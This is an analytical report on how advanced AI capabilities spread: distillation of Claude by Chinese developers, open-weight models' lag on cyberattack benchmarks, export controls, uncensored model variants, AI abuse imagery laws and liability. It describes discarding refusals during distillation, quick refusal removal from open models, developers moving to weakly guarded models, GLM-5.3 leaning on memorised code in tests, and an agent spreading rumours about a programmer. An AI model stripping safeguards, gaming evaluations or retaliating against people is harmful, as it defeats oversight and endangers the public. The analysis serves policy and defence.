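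Distillation saves a competitor much of the work of learning what a good answer looks like, but it doesn't replace pretraining. If the competitor collected 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, it would have 150 billion tokens, which is an enormous amount for fine-tuning but only 1.5% of the 10 trillion tokens in LeCun's example of pretraining.

The weaker model doesn't inherit the stronger one's safeguards, since the competitor can discard the refusals in the third step. Anthropic also says that, in its own research, distillation could help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers contained little about those subjects, because the model's general reasoning improved and it could apply that reasoning to any subject. If that is right, a developer can't prevent the spread of a dangerous capability just by blocking dangerous questions.

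### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's estimates of unauthorised distillation grew quickly in 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic published counts for five companies. The last column of the table divides each count by the length of the period it covers.

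| Developer | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

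The counts add up to about 190 million, which news reports round to nearly 200 million. They cover periods of very different lengths, so they are a poor guide to who did most. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Some of these exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests and saved at least some of the answers. But the counts leave out answers that developers bought from resellers. Anthropic says that SenseTime did this, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

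Anthropic describes its attributions as high-confidence, but outsiders can't check them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. VOA reports that OpenAI also said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Two companies reporting the same behaviour is better evidence than one, although both have the same commercial interest in the accusation.

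The dispute became political in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build the model and of using restricted Nvidia processors in Thailand. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

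The denial and the accusation could both be partly true, because a developer can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers. The claim about Fable is harder to believe. Fable came out only about five weeks before K3, and the US export order made it unavailable for part of that time. By Anthropic's own account, Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of models.

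The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers some indirect evidence. K3 did well on general tests but poorly on writing cyberattacks, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, because Claude's safeguards block such requests. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put little effort into cybersecurity. The first explanation also fits badly with Anthropic's finding that distilled reasoning carries over to cybersecurity.

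### Whether countermeasures slow the copying

Anthropic looks for accounts that belong to the same organisation, blocks requests that resemble distillation and asks customers who seem suspicious to prove who they are. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the saved text less useful for training but means that honest customers can't see the full reasoning either.

Restricting access seems to help. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos, which the public can't access. It says Z.ai tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, but gave up when Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

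An unnamed person gave Reuters a similar account of Moonshot, which has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to use. If these accounts are right, one company's countermeasures push distillers towards the strongest model that is still poorly protected. The countermeasures then gain as much time as that model lags behind the best one.

The evidence of actual delay is recent and comes from unnamed people. In late November, two of them told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Neither company immediately responded, according to The Business Times. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, about four times as many as Z.ai's existing model, so it might have been late anyway. In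 the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It has 750 billion weights, and Z.ai says it performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion.

### Getting there independently

Even perfect protection against theft and distillation would not keep a capability scarce for ever. Suppose that training a model to a certain level costs $90 million today, and that better methods and cheaper processors cut the cost by two-thirds each year. Another developer would pay $30 million next year and $10 million the year after. In general,

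years until a budget *B* is enough = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(1/*r*)

where *C* is today's cost and *r* is the fraction of the cost that remains after each year. With *r* at one-third, a group with $1 million would have to wait about four years. The figures are invented, but costs don't have to fall quite so fast for a capability that only a few companies can afford to come within reach of many more.

The cost of using a capability also falls. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from about five months later, cost $0.28, or 98% less. The difference was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, or 60% less. AISI used advertised prices, so the real costs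 may differ.

Closed models are getting cheaper to run too. In an AISI test described below, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released less than three months earlier.

### How far open models lag

An open-weight equivalent of a closed model is a useful sign that a capability has spread. Researchers estimate the delay by comparing release dates:

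lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

The result is a length of time, so it can be small even when the difference in scores is large. If closed models improve very fast, an open model that is four months behind may be much weaker than the best closed one.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its index of general capability to estimate the lag at about four months. In July AISI published an estimate for cybersecurity. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with more than ten years' experience. It also ran them ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

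On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put open models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the true lag may be shorter, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

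In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but only one from December 2025 overall. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put the same model five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cybersecurity index to rate GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

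| Open model | Tester | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | General capability | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General capability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated company networks | just under 7 months |
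| GLM-5.3 | Epoch | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated lag varies by several months depending on the test, so a single figure is suitable only for rough planning. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, but the developer usually has the capability for some time before that, and so would anyone who had stolen the weights.

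### A capability from April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent should appear between 7 August and 7 November. Andrew Strait of AISI gave a similar estimate in June, saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

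Kimi K3 came out in July, just before the window opened, and did not match Mythos Preview. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best closed models.

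Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held the weights back for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model, which puts the open release a little under five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers tested the model and concluded that such models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference.

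Anthropic had warned that this would happen, and it sells a competing product, so other tests matter, but their results are less clear. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model released in December 2025.

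In separate tests, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. The model used code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. ExploitBench also uses public code, so memory may inflate its scores. Closed models use remembered code too, so memory may distort the comparison between two models less than it inflates each model's score.

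A test on new material avoids this problem. A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave seven models the same leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and that both matched or beat the five closed models. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI and did not include Mythos. Finding a flaw in a small web application is also only part of an attack.

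The prediction therefore held for writing attacks on known flaws, near the early end of the window. The evidence suggests GLM-5.3 is somewhat further behind on long operations across a network.

GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly later training can change a model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had not achieved full control on any of the 41 flaws in the government test. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months. Some of the improvement may have come from distillation, since Anthropic says Z.ai was collecting cybersecurity answers from American models shortly before the release.

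Closed models improved in the meantime. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published on 1 December. The test simulated the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research, with no attack route deliberately built in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can do this would appear between January and April 2027. It could appear later, because AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of the lag might not apply to the largest recent jumps.

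### Limits on computing power

Governments can try to lengthen the lag. The United States has restricted sales of advanced processors to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Trump administration announced rules against this on 16 November, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), and they took effect three days later.

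Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with advanced computing above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 H100 processors. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced processors to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. VOA reports that guidance from 1 December gives some operators that already provide such computing services until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

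The threshold can obstruct the pretraining of large new models, but a company below it can still retrain models that already exist. At the earlier rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour per H100, 750 H100s perform 9 × 10²⁰ an hour. They would take almost 13 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the scale at which China proposes to control a model. But fine-tuning a model with 700 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, which they could do in under five hours.

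Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction. He told VOA that measures against distillation work sooner and affect the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing mainly affect the large pretraining runs for flagship models. One person told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 could then arrive around the middle of 2027. This is a secondhand account of an internal worst-case forecast, and Moonshot is reportedly looking for computing in Europe and considering Chinese processors.

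The rule will affect companies differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its processors. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. He adds that the change could later make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, so the rule may gain time but reduce Washington's influence.

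### Limits on weights

China has also proposed controls on exports of advanced AI. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers 23 AI technologies. Its thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The draft would exempt weights that are already public and access through apps, websites and other online services. The text was still a draft when the public consultation opened, and the consultation ran until 15 November, so readers would need to check for a final version before treating these thresholds as law.

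A size limit can miss a small model with a dangerous skill. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size threshold if it were new. GLM-5.3, with about 700 billion, would not exceed it, even though it came much closer than Kimi K3 did to Mythos Preview in building attacks. The leaderboard test would help only if the leaderboard measured the dangerous skill.

The draft might also cause very little delay. A ministry spokesperson said open-source AI would get immediate clearance when its developer files for it, but Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

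Neither government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at points that someone controls. For example, the American order of 12 June required a licence only for foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody could switch off downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 in this way.

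Limits on computing don't help much here either. Kimi K3 fits in the memory of about 35 processors, less than a twentieth of the American threshold, and smaller models need far fewer.

### What defenders can do in the interval

The time open models take to catch up determines the head start (*L* in the earlier formula) of defenders who can use a restricted closed model. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

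After flaws are found, software makers have to repair them and customers have to install the updates. Software makers would have had to fix about 69 flaws a day to repair 10,000 between 7 April and the end of August. The table shows the share of machines still unprotected when an open model arrives, assuming that share halves at regular intervals after a repair comes out.

| Time for the unprotected share to halve | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
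|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A hospital that can't easily restart its machines may be in the last row, and a longer lag would help it very little. It needs other protection, such as separating old machines from the rest of its network.

AISI's December test suggests that some of the time could also go to improving how organisations detect and respond to intrusions. The machines on the simulated network had automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring for attacks or responding to them. The median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice it. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours, so defenders should expect less time as models improve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and stressed that the result doesn't prove a model could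 evade a capable security team.

In biology, defenders can concentrate on the step at which a design becomes a physical object. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works regardless of which model the customer used, and it doesn't depend on recalling any weights. But screening needs to be close to universal. If one company in ten doesn't screen, an attacker who approaches ten companies at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. Screening can also miss newly designed sequences that don't resemble any known dangerous ones, and companies can use the time gained to test their screening against them.

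### Adaptation or denial

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that the danger of releasing them was exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he recalls claiming a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden break.

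A rush of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then strained emergency responders. Lambert still largely stands by his view, though he says he is nervous and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

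October's events don't settle the matter. A defender may have been the first to find a disclosed flaw, and Lambert doesn't show how many of the attacks involved an open model. His claim about April has a more basic weakness, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. If the world coped with GLM-5.3, the restriction he thinks was unnecessary may be part of the reason.

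He has a stronger case about where further effort should go. In the table above, if the unprotected share halves every three months and the lag is four months, 40% of machines are exposed when the open model arrives. Extending the lag to seven months cuts that to 20%. Keeping the four-month lag but patching three times as fast cuts it to 6%, and restriction alone would need a one-year lag to match that. But with no lag, every machine would be exposed on the first day, however fast its owner could patch. For software, a few months of restriction are worth having, and after that faster patching is probably a better use of further effort.

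The balance is different for biological weapons because the vaccine in the earlier example took 24 months, much longer than any lag in the published estimates. If defenders start that work only when a restricted model first shows the capability, they can't expect to finish before an open model has it. Either the restriction has to last for years, or measures such as DNA screening have to be in place beforehand.

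## Dealing with harmful versions and assigning responsibility

Once a model's weights are public, defenders also have to deal with copies that someone has deliberately made more harmful. The most common kind is the uncensored variant, a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The founder of Mindgard, an AI security company, told CBS News that every open-weight model has one. Nobody can recall these copies, but websites can stop distributing them, prosecutors can charge the people behind the worst of them, and courts can decide who pays for the damage.

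### How many uncensored variants there are

Most public counts come from Hugging Face, where people label the models they upload. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) gives figures for 2024 and May 2026. Those figures cover variants made with one popular method, and CBS News later searched for the same label. The July figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer. It also includes two other labels.

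| Date | Uncensored variants listed on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 |
| July 2026 | over 6,500 (three labels) |
| October 2026 | over 8,000 |

The number rose about tenfold by May 2026. The smaller changes after that may partly reflect different ways of counting. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories to find altered models, so a total means little without knowing how it was counted.

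Counting listings can give too high a number of models because people often upload the same one in several compressed formats, or too low a number because a criminal who wants to avoid attention can leave the label off. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use these models, had to find the models by tracing which ones people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from which others.

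Downloads are even harder to interpret. The maker of one tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 variants, with 13 million downloads in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. That is about 3,700 downloads per variant. At the monthly rate given earlier, the original gpt-oss-120b alone would reach 13 million downloads in a little over four months. The 13 million figure is the toolmaker's claim about his own product, and the number of users may be much lower because one person or automated system can download a file many times.

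### What a listing means

Listing an uncensored model is not in itself harmful. Two specialists told WXXI News that police can use one to simulate a terrorist attack and that security researchers can use one to study criminals' methods. People also have ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as writing fiction about crime. The toolmaker compares a model to a search engine and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable.

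The public evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News describes accounts on X that reported making pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Better evidence is hard to collect because the models run on people's own computers. The download count alone can't show how many crimes result. Thirteen million downloads would mean 13 crimes if one in a million led to a crime, or 13,000 if one in a thousand did.

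Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information altered models provide than about their encouragement. In demonstrations, some produced enthusiastic responses to a plan to build a bomb. This could matter even if the instructions are wrong or easy to find elsewhere, because an isolated person may need agreement more than instructions. The concern is plausible, but the demonstrations don't show how often this happens.

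### What hosts prohibit and remove

Hugging Face bans content designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content made without explicit consent. It can remove files and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the company's rules. At least for Australian users, the policy also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their material to generate child abuse or pro-terror content.

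These rules don't clearly cover uncensored variants. A model that answers everything will answer a request for malicious code, but its maker may not have designed it for that. Hugging Face therefore has to judge what a model was made for, and Stokel-Walker found that it did so inconsistently. In early October it removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had openly advertised for attacks. In November the same uploader still had several other unrestricted models on the site, including another altered GLM-5.3. Models that other people had advertised for attacks just as openly also remained. The creators of one claimed to have tested its ability to produce working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

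GitHub, which hosts tools that remove refusals, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that others could turn into an attack, because such code has educational value. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* is stricter about sexual imagery. It bans any project that encourages or even suggests using AI to create child abuse imagery or sexual images of people without their consent, and the company considers how a project is configured and marketed.

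Taking down a listing won't stop a skilled criminal, who could remove a model's refusals without help. A Financial Times reporter did this to one of Meta's open models in less than ten minutes without special equipment. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but told Stokel-Walker that offering the finished models to everyone still makes a difference. Some people who would download a ready-made model won't make one themselves, and removal probably affects them most.

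The effect also depends on speed. Suppose a new variant gets half of its eventual downloads in the first week, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. If the host removes it after *w* weeks, then

share of downloads prevented = (1/2)ʷ

Removing the file after one week prevents 50% of the downloads, but removing it after four weeks prevents only 6%. Both figures assume nobody uploads the file elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found in 2025 that Hugging Face held copies of models first hosted on Civitai, and that an archive linked to the copies and helped people find them. A host acting alone may therefore only change where people get the file.

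### Models altered to make sexual images

Some altered image models are the clearest case of models trained for harm. They have gained a harmful skill, and their purpose is often obvious from the file name. An uncensored language model is a less clear case, because it has lost a restriction but may still have many uses.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it taken down, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that these included 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. The charity put 65% of these videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos it saw. AI material is still a small share of what the charity handles.

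According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The rise from 13 to 3,443 therefore doesn't measure how fast offenders increased production. The report also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, which likely caused much of the increase.

In December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum. Some could reproduce the faces of known abuse victims or child actors. Offenders had trained models on images of a girl the charity calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and people can still use those models to make new images of her. This is one reason the charity rejects the argument that synthetic images have no victim.

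Offenders on these forums also prefer open models. They warn each other away from AI services that run on a company's servers, because the company could identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use one. Casper and colleagues describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery.

The same methods produce sexual images of adults. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions indicated a sexual purpose, but the count covers all models of identifiable people, and some may have had harmless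 uses.

Hugging Face hosts such models too, although they break its rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that the company had removed only some of the models journalists flagged. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one user had more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of women in politics, including members of Congress.

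AI Forensics, a European non-profit, measured demand for such tools in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face lets people run models on its servers through pages called Spaces. The researchers asked the nine most popular image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The team then set up a decoy that looked like an ordinary editing tool but produced no images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, 73% of them sexual. Engadget reports that 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which is about 53 requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of safeguards.

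One decoy can't show what all Hugging Face users want, and people looking for a free, unrestricted editor may be unusual. The test of Spaces is stronger evidence against the host, which could filter what people do with models on its own servers.

### Laws against the tools

Most laws on abuse imagery punish people for making, sharing or keeping the images. Legislators have begun to cover the models as well, but several of the new laws aren't yet in force.

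| Place | What the law covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Models and other tools for creating child sexual abuse images | Passed on 29 April 2026; still not in force in late August |
| UK | Tools for making sexual images of people without consent | Passed; awaiting implementation in June 2026 |
| EU | AI systems that create child sexual abuse imagery or intimate imagery without consent | In force as an amendment to the AI Act; the ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
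| EU | A proposed crime of creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed for child abuse imagery | Under negotiation in March 2026 |
| US | The images, under federal law; no explicit federal offence for the models | As of March 2026 |

The British offence is the most detailed. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply across the UK. Ministers have to bring it into force by regulations, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the first set, on 29 June, covered only some parts of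 the Act. Anyone relying on the offence would need to check whether later regulations have brought it into force.

Because of the words "made or adapted", the offence probably doesn't cover a general image model that someone could misuse, but it does cover a version fine-tuned on abuse images. To tell them apart, prosecutors could look at the training data, the name and the advertising, much as a host does. If police find such a version on a seized computer, the possession offence lets them charge the owner without proving that the owner produced any images with it.

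A host isn't liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly after finding out. This is fair to a company that stores millions of files, but it gives a host little reason to look for illegal ones. Reports from outsiders therefore matter a great deal, because once a charity or journalist sends a host a link to an illegal model, the host can no longer claim ignorance and loses its protection if it leaves the file up. A director who consents to the offence or knowingly ignores it can also be prosecuted personally.

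Under these laws, a developer that tested a model for this harm the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological harm would risk committing a crime by producing the images. IWF therefore welcomed a British plan to let approved organisations test whether models can produce them.

The EU's ban comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It also covers intimate images of adults, which the British offence for child abuse images doesn't. A ban on AI systems works well against a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs, but probably less well against an anonymous person on a dark-web forum, whom the police have to find first.

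### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act also places general duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how the model works and having a policy on copyright. If a customer fine-tunes that model, somebody has to decide whether the customer is now a provider too. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 answer this with a test based on computing:

computing used for the modification > computing used to train the original ÷ 3

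For a model whose original training took 10²⁵ operations, the line is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose this model has 100 billion weights and someone removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens. By the earlier approximation, this takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

or less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the amount that would make the person a provider. The table gives other examples, using the earlier assumptions about the speed and price of processors.

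| Modification | Operations | Share of the one-third line | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 10 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002% | $20 |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% | $2,000 |
| An attack with a large budget | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 45% | $5 million |
| Reaching the line | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | $11 million |

Some methods remove refusals by editing the weights without a training run, which takes even less computing. An attacker with millions of dollars, like the one OpenAI imagined in its test, could also stay under the threshold. The guidelines set a lower threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations for a smaller model when the modifier can't find out how much computing its original training used, but removing refusals takes far less than that too.

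The rule makes sense partly because it spares the thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary work. An insurer that teaches a model to sort claims shouldn't have to write the documents that the original developer writes. A large training run is a reasonable sign that someone has made a substantially new model, but a poor sign of danger, because a modifier can make a model much more harmful with very little computing. Regulators need other rules for harmful modifications, and modifiers below the threshold must still obey the criminal law and can still be sued.

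### The law of dogs

Courts have long handled cases in which an animal causes harm its owner didn't intend. English law has three rules that could help with AI.

Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, has to pay for the damage it causes even if the keeper was careful. Lawyers call this strict liability. The victim's own fault can still be a defence.

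The second covers known tendencies. Dogs aren't a dangerous species under the Act, but a keeper is liable if they knew their dog had an unusual characteristic that made injury likely, or likely to be severe. The characteristic may appear only in particular circumstances. In *Curtis v Betts*, reported in 1990, a bull mastiff attacked a boy as its owners were loading it into their car. The owners were liable because they knew the dog fiercely defended what it regarded as its territory, including the back of the car. Many American states go further and make owners liable for a dog's first bite, even if they had no warning.

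The third is a duty of control. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, if a dog is dangerously out of control, its owner commits a crime, and so does anyone else in charge of it at the time. An owner who wasn't there has a defence if they had left the dog with someone they reasonably believed to be fit and proper. The Act also restricts certain types, such as the pit bull terrier. Critics object that a dog's type poorly predicts its behaviour, and the same criticism applies to rules that classify models by size or computing power.

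Strict liability for dangerous kinds would suit a model adapted to make child abuse imagery, because such a model has no legitimate use that the rule might discourage. General models are much harder to classify this way. GLM-5.3, for example, is useful for programming and also good at building attacks.

Liability for known tendencies would put developers who test their models at a disadvantage. If a developer trains its own model towards harm and finds a danger, a victim could use the results in court to show that the developer knew, while a developer that never ran the test could plead ignorance. A court or legislature can remove this disadvantage by asking what a competent test would have revealed. The British offence for abuse imagery takes a similar approach, since a defendant must prove both that they didn't know what the model was and that they had no cause to suspect.

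The duty of control applies differently to closed and open models. A developer that lets a vetted partner use its model resembles an owner who leaves a dog with a fit and proper person. A developer that publishes the weights can't argue that every stranger who downloads them is a fit and proper person. But under the Animals Act, a keeper's responsibility ends when someone else becomes the keeper, so the developer could argue that each downloader is responsible for their own copy.

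### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, uses a comparison with dogs to classify AI agents, which are systems that act in the world with little direction. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts agents by how much harm they can do and by whether they have a responsible owner who can control them.

| Weinstock's animal | Potential harm | Clear owner | His example |
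|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An airline's chatbot that offered a customer a discount |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A military AI system |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

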